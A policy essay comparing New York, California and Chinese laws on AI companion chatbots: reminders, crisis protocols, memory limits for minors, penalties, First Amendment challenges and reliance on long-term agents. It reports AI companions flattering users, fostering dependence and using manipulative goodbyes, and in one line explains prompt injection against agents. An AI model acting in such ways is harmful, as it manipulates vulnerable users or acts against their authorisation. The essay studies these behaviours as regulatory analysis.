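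Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. Reminders meant to weaken that attachment could therefore strengthen it. They could also make isolated people feel more alone by telling them that their one source of support is not a person.

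Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious warning is that a reminder might lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide. That message does not show that a reminder contributed, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. A fixed three-hour rule does not allow a pause, even if the user is in crisis when the reminder is due.

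Fraser and colleagues think notices are worth having because they are cheap and may help some users, but that notices alone are not enough. This is a good argument for an opening notice, but a weaker one for repeating it on a timer.

### Crisis protocols

All twelve state laws also require a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help. Usually a provider may not offer the chatbot without such a protocol. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires providers to base those steps on clinical expertise.

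These protocols suit an immediate danger far better than a notice does, but they do little about dependence. A company could fully meet this duty and still design its companion to keep users talking all night.

California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms.

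Fraser and colleagues see more promise in measures that move a distressed user towards someone or something safer. OpenAI has adopted some voluntarily, such as switching the user to a less emotive model or notifying a teenager's parents. These measures depend on detecting distress reliably, which OpenAI admits is difficult.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's law for minors, S9051B, restricts the relationship much more directly. The New York State Senate's text prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

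- suggests that it is human or alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character
- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- presents something as its personal opinion, or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user or is sycophantic
- raises the user's emotions without being asked
- uses health or personal information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier
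- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- has any other feature that the attorney general adds by regulation because it simulates a relationship or deceives minors
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults or professionals
- puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produces sexually explicit material.

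Several of these duties match the evidence well. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions that increased attachment claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. New York now bars claims of feelings for minors and restricts much of the personal interest. But the trial involved only adults, so the effect on teenagers could be larger or smaller.

Other items cover harmless behaviour. The rule on opinions applies even when the user asks for an opinion, so a chatbot could break it by telling a pupil which of two essay openings it prefers. The company could probably comply by having it write "the first is clearer" instead of "I prefer the first", which would hardly change the relationship. A history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln would be harder to make compliant, since Lincoln was human. A tutoring bot that calls itself "your tutor" may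 be claiming a professional relationship.

The list also leaves out what people talk about. In the same trial, warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. A child in New York can still discuss her parents' divorce with a chatbot every night, as long as she raises the subject herself and it responds plainly. Legislators had good reason to allow this, because a chatbot that refused all personal topics would turn away children looking for help. But this means rules about a chatbot's manner can prevent only some of the reliance.

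### The twelve-hour rule

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at 8 a.m. that her parents are separating. The chatbot may refer to this at lunchtime if she is still in the same session, but by 9 p.m. it is no longer allowed to, even if she never closed the conversation. If she starts a new session at 9 a.m., the chatbot is immediately barred from referring to the separation unless she brings it up again.

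For most children, the ban on using earlier sessions will matter more than the twelve-hour limit. The limit mainly stops a company from avoiding that ban by keeping one session open for months. The law does not define a session, so companies will have some freedom to decide when one ends.

The rule covers the use of information about the user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user", but not its storage, and it has no exception for safety. As worded, it means a chatbot that learned about a child's nut allergy on Monday could not take it into account when suggesting a recipe on Tuesday. It also could not use the fact that she had described a suicide plan the day before. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry such warnings between conversations, might therefore be unlawful when the user is a minor in New York. It is unclear whether the attorney general's regulations could add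 a safety exception.

The benefit is less certain than these drawbacks. Memory made little difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it seemed to matter more in the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied. They recommend giving users clear ways to delete memories, reset the relationship or leave without guilt. A child could then erase her conversations about the separation but keep the note about the allergy.

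### Adam's Law in California

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, mostly sets defaults that parents can change. Under the text GovBuddy reproduces, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must:

- turn persistent memory off
- turn push notifications off
- limit each continuous session to one hour
- limit total use of its companion chatbots to two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, using an account linked to the child's. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator can turn memory on for them by default if the operator has effective controls, such as one that stops the chatbot from using memory to return to high-risk topics. Users of this age can also reopen an old conversation, as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. California's definition of memory excludes safety information, so the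 state avoids the problem with suicide plans that New York has created.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output. For example, a chatbot should not simulate romantic interest in a child, claim a special understanding of her, discourage her from taking breaks, or ask her to buy something to keep the relationship going. It also should not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support or praise her out of proportion to the context. "Reasonable measures" is a less strict standard than New York's prohibition, and it suits a technology that does not always follow its instructions.

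Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The statute ties this duty to releases, although GovBuddy's summary calls it annual. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". This standard could exclude much of the risk, since the strongest dependence seems to occur in a small group of users who may react quite differently from a typical child.

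Independent auditors must then check whether operators comply. Operators must have existing chatbots audited by the start of 2029 and every two years after that. Auditors must describe how an operator tested its safeguards, but the law does not specify how well they must work. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. OpenAI will therefore need an audit years before most companion start-ups do, even though the start-ups' products may be riskier for each user.

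Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the new duties replace three that SB 243 imposed when an operator knew a user was a minor: disclosing that the chatbot was AI, suggesting a break every three hours, and taking steps to prevent sexually explicit content. There appears to be a gap, because the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of the replacements do not begin until 1 July. SB 243's suicide protocol and its notice for users who might be misled remain in force throughout.

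### What China requires

China's final Measures address dependence among users of all ages. According to Latham & Watkins, providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace real social contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated, and remind them again after every two consecutive hours of use.

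The rules on leaving are more specific. Users must be able to end a conversation easily, for example by typing a keyword, and the provider may not try to keep them talking. This would prohibit the manipulative goodbyes that researchers found in five of six companion apps. Users can also copy or delete their chat history, much as Namvarpour and colleagues recommend. Where possible, a provider must give notice before shutting down a service.

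China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits and reminders. Parents can see summaries of their child's use and block particular characters.

The December 2025 draft already contained much of this, including the two-hour reminder and the rules on leaving. It also required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. According to Latham & Watkins, the final text requires the provider to intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, which seems to leave more of the response to software.

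### From classifying products to switching off features

Legislators could instead have kept children away from companion chatbots. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he supported the bill's aim but objected that it could "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for children. Adam's Law, which followed a year later, leaves the chatbot available with some features switched off.

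| | New York, S9051B | California, Adam's Law | China, final Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for minors | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | Allowed, but users can delete their history |
| Romance with minors | No claim of any personal relationship | Reasonable measures to prevent simulated romantic interest | No virtual partners |
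| Time limits for minors | None | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | Set in a special mode for minors |
| Parents' power to relax the rules | None | They can change the default settings | They can add restrictions, such as blocking characters |
| Protection of adults from dependence | Only if the operator has not checked their age | Only if the operator has not determined their age | Yes |

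Restricting features instead of banning products makes mistakes about coverage less harmful. If a court decides that a tutoring bot is a companion, a ban would take it away from every pupil, while Adam's Law would let a parent turn its memory back on. Legislators can also cover general assistants without treating every use of them as companionship.

The method depends on choosing the right features, though, and there is little evidence for that choice. Connecticut has stayed closer to the approach Newsom rejected. Tobey and colleagues report that the state prohibits a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion was capable of certain harmful interactions.

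### When a company removes features suddenly

A safety measure can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. Fraser and colleagues describe how OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less emotional, faced a backlash and reports of emotional loss, and then restored some of the intimacy. Replika had a similar experience when it tried to reduce overdependence.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines posts by users who had lost a chatbot companion or found it changed. Those who saw the chatbot as very human often described grief or heartbreak, while the others mostly complained about the service. In some posts, a safeguard upgrade or new model had made the companion end the relationship, and users experienced this as a breakup that the company had forced on them.

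*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts about Character.AI, around a fifth of those studied. Some users described intense grief after a favourite chatbot became inaccessible. People who post about their companions are probably more attached than most, so the study doesn't show how common these reactions are among all users.

New York's law could cause such losses on a large scale. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after the governor signed it, which LaCasse notes gives companies little time to prepare. A 16-year-old who has talked to the same character for a year may find on New Year's Day that it no longer calls itself her friend or mentions anything she has told it. The law does not require the company to warn her. California allows nearly ten months before its main restrictions begin but also requires no warning.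 China's notice rule applies when a service ends, but not when it changes.

This is a reason to make the transition carefully and to act before more children become attached. Fraser and colleagues recommend gradual changes with adequate notice. A legislature could apply restrictions to new accounts immediately, since those users have not yet formed an attachment, and give existing users several weeks' warning. Dangerous features, such as sexual role-play with children, should still end immediately.

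### Penalties and who can sue

California's companion law, SB 243, lets victims sue, and its author, Senator Steve Padilla, promotes this as a right for families. New York's 2025 companion law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, though Fraser and colleagues write that it also lets victims sue.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
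| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and destruction of data |
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | Prosecutors: up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional. Families: actual damages |
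| China, final Measures | Regulators | Fines up to about $15,000 in serious cases, or $30,000 if someone's life or health suffers; suspension of the service |

The American penalties could add up quickly. If an operator negligently left memory on for 10,000 children, the maximum under Adam's Law would be:

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

S9051B doesn't specify whether a violation means one child, one conversation or one reply. If a court counted each child once, the maximum penalty for the same number of children would be $250 million. China's fines are trivial for a large company, so the threat of a service suspension probably matters much more.

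Families will find it hard to use Adam's Law against gradual dependence. A child who sues for emotional harm must show that a violation caused her serious emotional distress. She can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the restricted outputs, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Fraser and colleagues add that the cost and stress of litigation deter many victims. They prefer Australia's system, in which companies must handle complaints, report to the regulator every year and employ trust and safety staff, with fines of up to A$49.9 million.

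### Family law as a model

Some scholars want duties that respond to the relationship as a whole. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, argues that when one party to a relationship has power over the other, a state that chooses not to intervene leaves that power in place. A company that designs a companion to encourage attachment and profits from that attachment has this kind of power over its users.

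Huntington proposes borrowing methods from family law, such as requiring qualifications before someone takes on a sensitive role, without treating chatbots as spouses or parents. People need a licence to sell therapy, though not to advise a friend about depression. By the same reasoning, a company that markets a therapy bot should first have to show evidence that it works and prevent it from having romantic conversations. For general companionship, Huntington suggests lighter measures for adults, such as warning labels, and stricter ones for minors.

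The licensing proposal is the most practical, because regulators already know how to assess evidence for a treatment. But it would miss many products people use for support, because whether it applies depends on how a company markets its bot.

Family law is less helpful on emotional abuse. Only a minority of US states explicitly regulate it between partners, partly because it is hard to define and prove. Huntington points out that proof should be easier with chatbots, since companies appear to keep records of conversations. Emotional abuse is still hard to define, though, because a companion's jealous behavior might be abusive to one user but part of a story that another user chose.

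### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose an open-ended duty for companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that lists of banned features address particular risks but do not reduce the company's power over its users. Companies that benefit from people's reliance should owe them something in return, as the law already expects in employment and many other relationships.

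Companies would object that such a duty gives them no usable standard. Suppose an adult talks to a companion for three hours every evening and says it makes her happier. A provider could not tell from the words "best interests" whether to limit her use, suggest a break or leave her alone. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection. They describe how Britain began with a broad duty of care for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. They want to avoid that outcome, so under their proposal, following official guidance would count in a company's favour but would not settle whether it had met its duty.

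The objection is strong against a duty to act in users' best interests, because experts do not yet agree on when companionship helps or harms an adult. It is weaker against a duty to take reasonable care. Courts have long applied that standard to new products by asking what harm a company could foresee and what it could have done to prevent it at reasonable cost. Detailed rules can also be vague. New York does not define "flattery", and a company could owe $25,000 for misjudging what counts.

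A duty of reasonable care would also cover harms that the lists leave out. A company that deletes a companion overnight may comply with every rule in S9051B, even though reports from Replika and ChatGPT users have made users' distress easy to foresee. Under a duty of care, the company would have to explain why it gave no warning. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known dangers alongside the general duty, so that companies have clear minimum requirements. They leave the duty's exact limits to future work, so a legislature would still have to define them.

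## Do free speech and adult choice limit what the law can do?

Relational rules invite free speech objections that compute rules mostly avoid, because enforcing them can require judging what a model says. To enforce New York's law for minors, the attorney general has to read a chatbot's messages and decide whether they flatter the user, while a regulator enforcing a compute threshold only counts arithmetic operations. AI laws that don't concern relationships can still face free speech objections. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's argument that developing a model is itself expressive. If courts accepted that argument, even rules about training could be open to challenge.

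In the US, the First Amendment restricts laws that burden speech. A court applying it to a law on AI companions would have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, whose rights are at stake, whether the law applies because of what the chatbot says, and how strictly to review the law.

### Whether output is speech, and whose

One argument against free speech protection is that a language model's output is not speech because there is no communicative intent behind it. The argument rests on how the models work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

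The law professor Eric Goldman finds this hard to take seriously. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is what speech is, and that courts should ask who the speaker is. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but the company that trains it and writes its persona does. However, a company that calls a chatbot's messages its own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility for them if someone sues for defamation.

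Companies can avoid that problem by relying on their users' right to receive information. This right matters most for adults, and it does not depend on whether a model means anything by what it writes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one argument for it, which is that a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders if their output had no protection. Even for people who dislike companion apps, that is a good reason to protect output in some form.

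### What the judge decided in Garcia

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). At this early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

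Goldman and the Free Speech Center at MTSU, a university centre in Tennessee, describe the main parts of the order:

- Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".
- Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, could assert its users' right to receive that output.
- Product liability claims could proceed if they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not if they concerned ideas or expressions within it.
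- Negligence claims could proceed, as could claims against Google. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The first point left open whether a language model's output is speech. Some accounts went further. Courthouse News, for example, reported that Conway had said language models "are not speech". Her objection was that the company had compared its characters to those in video games, which courts protect, without explaining how the two were alike.

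Free speech advocates criticised the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls its First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". FIRE also notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal at that stage, and the case ended before any appeal court considered the First Amendment question. After the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges are free to disagree with Conway. Her order also concerned a private lawsuit, so she did not have to decide whether a state may regulate companions by statute.

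The next ruling on whether chatbot output is speech may come from a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow whose husband died in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The case has little to do with companionship, but a ruling either way would affect companion laws too.

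### Rules on flattery and opinions

If output is protected, the test a law must pass depends on whether the law is content-based. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of an early version of SB 243, sets out the usual tests. A law is content-based if officials have to examine a message to determine whether someone has broken the law. Such a law faces strict scrutiny, so it must serve a compelling state interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest but need not be the least restrictive option. Courts are more lenient still about disclosures that states require from businesses.

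New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look content-based, because nobody can detect either without reading the messages. The state could answer that S9051B regulates "design features", much as Conway distinguished defects in an app from expression within it. But the statute defines most of those features by the outputs they generate. Goldman rejects Conway's distinction, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. That argument seems too sweeping for push notifications, which a company can turn off without changing what its chatbot writes, but it is much more persuasive for flattery.

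Under strict scrutiny, a court would also examine the evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. Much of the research on companions is also correlational. New York could cite trials in which warmth increased attachment, but it would still have to show that the attachment harms children.

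The state would also have to explain why a less restrictive rule would not work. In a 2000 case about sexual content on cable television, the Supreme Court preferred letting households block channels on request to restricting the broadcasts for everyone. Companies would make the same argument for parental controls. California's Adam's Law may be easier to defend on this point because parents can change its default settings, while New York's list is fixed.

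Some of New York's restrictions are more likely than others to survive a constitutional challenge. Misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, so the state could probably stop a companion from claiming to be human to sell a subscription. S9051B provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. The ban on encouraging self-harm could therefore still protect children even if a court struck down the ban on opinions.

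An early version of California's SB 243 would have barred companion chatbots from offering any user unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. EFF objected, doubting that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify keeping all adults from such features. It also called the bill's suicide protocol content-based and too vague, though it accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide. Legislators dropped the rule on rewards before passing the bill but kept the protocol.

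### Rulings on social media laws

NetChoice, the trade group that testified in Hawaii, won preliminary injunctions against three state laws that put similar restrictions on social media. A preliminary injunction blocks a law while the case continues, usually because the judge thinks the challenger is likely to win.

- Arkansas had banned designs, algorithms and features that platforms know can have harmful effects. A judge blocked the ban in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). This is the closest parallel to New York's list of features.
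- Virginia had set daily time limits for minors, which a judge blocked in February 2026 (DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026)). California's two-hour default for companions is similar. Virginia's law also let parents change the limit, so that flexibility may not be enough to save California's.
- Colorado had required platforms to tell minors about effects on their health. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a judge found this likely to violate the First Amendment. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend, because it states a fact that nobody disputes.

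States have won some of these cases. In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, saying that a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A state could make a similar argument about an AI companion's memory, which returns the user's own information. The comparison is weaker for a companion's tone, because a companion writes new sentences while a feed arranges existing posts. An appeal court had earlier found that the same law's ban on showing minors a post's "like" count was likely unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*).

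The timing of a lawsuit can also matter. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises the judge for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. The ruling is little guide to how a court would treat AI companions, because sexualised images are very different from flattery. Still, a company hoping to block S9051B before it takes effect on 1 January would be wise to sue quickly.

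NetChoice is already suing New York over other laws. On 13 November it challenged a requirement for warning messages on social media, arguing that the state cannot force websites to speak for it (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*).

### How rules for minors reach adults

S9051B lets adults use a chatbot with all the restricted features only after they show that they are adults. A 45-year-old who refuses the age check gets the children's version, which the bill bars from offering a personal opinion or using what he wrote last week about his divorce.

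The New York State Senate's text limits how operators can check a user's age. They may accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, use the information only for this check, and delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. At least one method must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. An operator could therefore offer a choice between a passport and a face scan, leaving a user who wanted to stay anonymous with no way to get the full version.

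That is a bigger drawback for a companion than for most websites. People may tell a chatbot about an affair or an addiction because it does not know who they are. Deleting the information quickly reduces the damage from a later leak, but some people will still refuse to provide it.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) objects that age checks force chatbots to collect more personal information. Ambrose wants Congress to require a "child flag" in phones and computers instead. A parent would turn it on once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on.

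New York treats everyone as a child until a check shows otherwise, so adults who decline the check to protect their privacy lose features. A flag is better for adults because it treats every user as an adult unless a parent changes the setting. But children whose parents never change it get the full version, so the flag would do least for children with little supervision, who may need the protection most.

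Courts have become more willing to accept age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. It also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media while a challenge continued. Masnick and Gellis report in *Netchoice stories* that a federal appeals court sided with Ohio in June 2026 over a law restricting minors' use of social media, and they warn that such requirements are spreading. But pornography is an easier case for a state because minors have no right to see it, whereas they do have a right to receive most opinions and advice.

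Another lawsuit could affect New York's checks. S9051B takes its approved methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds, and NetChoice sued to block that act in November 2026 (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). S9051B has a fallback standard for when the act's rules are not in effect, so its checks would not automatically end if NetChoice won. But a court's reasons for blocking one set of checks might apply to the other.

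### Adults who choose a companion

ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* describes disclosures, limits on gambling-like rewards, and professional involvement in mental health chatbots as reasonable. ITIF objects mainly to bans and to vague duties of "care" or "loyalty". A company that cannot tell what loyalty requires may overcorrect, for example by stopping its companion from discussing grief with anyone. Ambrose recommends parental controls over time, privacy and content, as well as safeguards for conversations about suicide, but advises against legal time limits and warning labels.

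Parental controls don't protect adults, so the argument against legal protections for them rests on their right to choose. That argument is strong when an adult understands the product and enjoys it. The state does not ask whether adults would be happier reading fewer novels or playing fewer games.

Supporters of broader rules doubt that adults choose freely. The California committee's analysis quotes Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who wrote that the allure of these systems "may make consent to these interactions illusory". They ask whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when, for many, the alternative is nothing. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the committee that companies design companions to be addictive.

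Loneliness alone cannot make consent illusory. Lonely people also join churches and dating sites, and few would want the law to disregard those decisions. The case for regulation is stronger when it concerns what a company does after someone has chosen. If an app makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, it works against their decision to leave, so banning that tactic protects choice. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to a wider worry, since a minority of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. But a rule against warmth would also affect users who don't respond that way.

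The law could instead give adults more control over the product by requiring an easy way to leave, a way to delete memories, and notice before a companion changes. These rules would also fit the First Amendment better, because a regulator could enforce most of them without judging what the chatbot writes.

Most US legislatures have avoided the dispute by concentrating on minors. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes even SB 243 as an effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors, though some of its duties cover everyone. The law gives less weight to a child's choices than to an adult's, and courts more readily accept that a state has a strong interest in protecting children. The deaths that most influenced legislators were also of teenagers. But age is a crude measure of who needs protection, since a New Yorker who is dependent on a companion chatbot at 17 can get every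 restricted feature back when she turns 18.

China's ban on inducing emotional dependence covers adults too. Chinese courts cannot strike down a regulation for violating free speech, so regulators did not have to prove that a narrower rule would fail. They can also control a chatbot's politics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". US free speech groups fear that a government could claim this kind of power if courts decided that chatbot output was not speech.

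## What would relational triggers mean for agents that work with one person for years?

Companion laws mostly deal with chatbots that only talk. An AI agent also acts for its user, for instance by booking, paying for and cancelling things. An agent that did this for the same person for years would have the memory and repeated contact that relational triggers depend on. But the main risk might be that the person could no longer manage without the agent, however they felt about it.

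### How close current products are

An agent that works with one person for years would remember her affairs, deal with her bank and her doctor, and contact her on its own initiative. It would also be hard to replace, because no other product would have the same history with her.

Products already do parts of this. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) describe a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. When a user says she is going home at six and needs a car, the assistant works out the destination, opens a ride service, and picks the vehicle and route. They say phone agents are at an early trial stage. Businesses have moved faster, with 40.3% of Chinese companies using agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024. But a researcher they quote says agents are still too unstable over long tasks to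 take on core business.

Security is another obstacle. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao cites research on open-source agents that found stolen credentials and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email make an agent do something its user never authorised.

The long-term effects of a capable personal agent are unknown. OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024, so nobody has used that feature for three years yet. The closest case may be the long-term user of a bookkeeping app whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, but an app that logs expenses does much less than an agent that pays bills.

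### A bad week after three years

Suppose that for three years a woman has let an agent manage her calendar and medical appointments, pay her bills and move money between her accounts. One week she cancels everything, and on Sunday the agent writes, "That looked like a hard week. How are you?"

The agent arguably met two of the three conditions in New York's 2025 companion law before it asked anything. It uses what it remembers to personalise its work, and her money and health are surely "matters personal to the user". The Sunday message may meet the third condition, an unprompted emotional question. But *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements". That description fits the agent, which makes bookings and payments, much better than it fits ChatGPT, so the law probably doesn't cover the agent.

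California's exclusion is less helpful to the company. SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for" a short list of purposes, including "productivity and analysis related to source information". That wording fits office work better than a conversation about a hospital scan, and if she answers the question honestly, she is using the agent for something else as well. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies. Without an exemption, coverage depends on whether the agent can meet a social need, and a kind question from an agent with three years of information about her life suggests that it can.

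No federal companion law is in force. Whether the latest version of the GUARD Act would cover the agent might depend on her reply. If she wrote that her sister was ill and the agent comforted her, the exchange would involve an emotional disclosure, one of the features the bill lists. But the bill aims to keep minors away from companions, so it would do little for her even if it covered the agent.

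China's Measures exclude work assistants unless they provide ongoing emotional interaction, and a single question is not ongoing interaction. If the agent asked every Sunday and discussed her week with her, it might lose the exclusion. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must also complete a safety assessment before adding human-like interaction features to an existing service. A company that deliberately introduced a weekly check-in might therefore need an assessment.

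| Test | If the agent never asks how she is | If it asks after the bad week | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Not covered | Probably not covered | The question, then the efficiency exclusion |
| California SB 243 | Possibly covered | Probably covered | Whether people use it only for listed purposes |
| GUARD Act, 2026 substitute | Probably not covered | Possibly covered | Whether she confides in it |
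| China, final Measures | Not covered | Not covered, unless such talks become regular | Whether emotional interaction is ongoing |

None of these results depends on whether the agent can spend her money, whether she could still run her own affairs, or how long it would take her to switch agents. The company could remove the Sunday question with one line in the system prompt, which might change the agent's legal status but would not change its access to her bank.

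Coverage wouldn't help much with the practical risks either. In New York and California, it would mainly require the provider to tell her that the agent is software and to have a protocol for suicidal users. The protocol could matter a great deal if she became suicidal, but neither duty would help if the agent had moved her savings to a worse account. China's Measures are more useful, because a covered provider must let users copy their data and must give notice before closing the service. But the Measures cover only emotionally engaging agents, so the provider of an efficient, impersonal agent with the same control over her life would not have to do either.

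Frontier laws don't fill this gap. Even if the agent's model exceeded every compute threshold, the resulting duties would concern catastrophic harm.

### Emotional and practical reliance

Practical reliance, unlike emotional reliance, is how much a user needs an AI to get things done. It can develop in three ways:

- Delegated authority: the agent has standing permission to pay, book or sign for her.
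- Lost skills: she no longer knows which bills are due or how to dispute one.
- Switching costs: a new agent would have to learn three years of preferences, and she would have to reconnect every account.

Some evidence suggests that people can lose skills this way. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and reading a colonoscopy is very different from household tasks such as paying a gas bill.

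A person can rely on an AI practically without relying on it emotionally, or the reverse. Someone might be unable to leave an agent she finds irritating, while someone else adores a companion that does no practical tasks for him. But the two kinds of reliance can also reinforce each other. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth slightly raised a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice. A user who feels that her agent cares about her may check the payments it makes less often.

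### Whether one trigger should cover both

One argument for a broad trigger comes from medical device law. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, object that companies can avoid clinical testing by describing a product as a companion when people use it much like therapy. They want regulators to classify products by what they do, because a product's most important functions may emerge only through use. By the same reasoning, a regulator should look at how much control an agent has over someone's affairs, whatever its maker calls it.

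That is a good reason to regulate practical reliance, but not to put it under the same trigger as emotional reliance. People normally depend on accountants, banks and glasses, and a trigger that covered every kind of reliance would also cover password managers. The two kinds of reliance also need different remedies. A reminder to take a break may help someone who has talked to an AI companion all evening, but it won't help someone whose agent failed to pay the rent.

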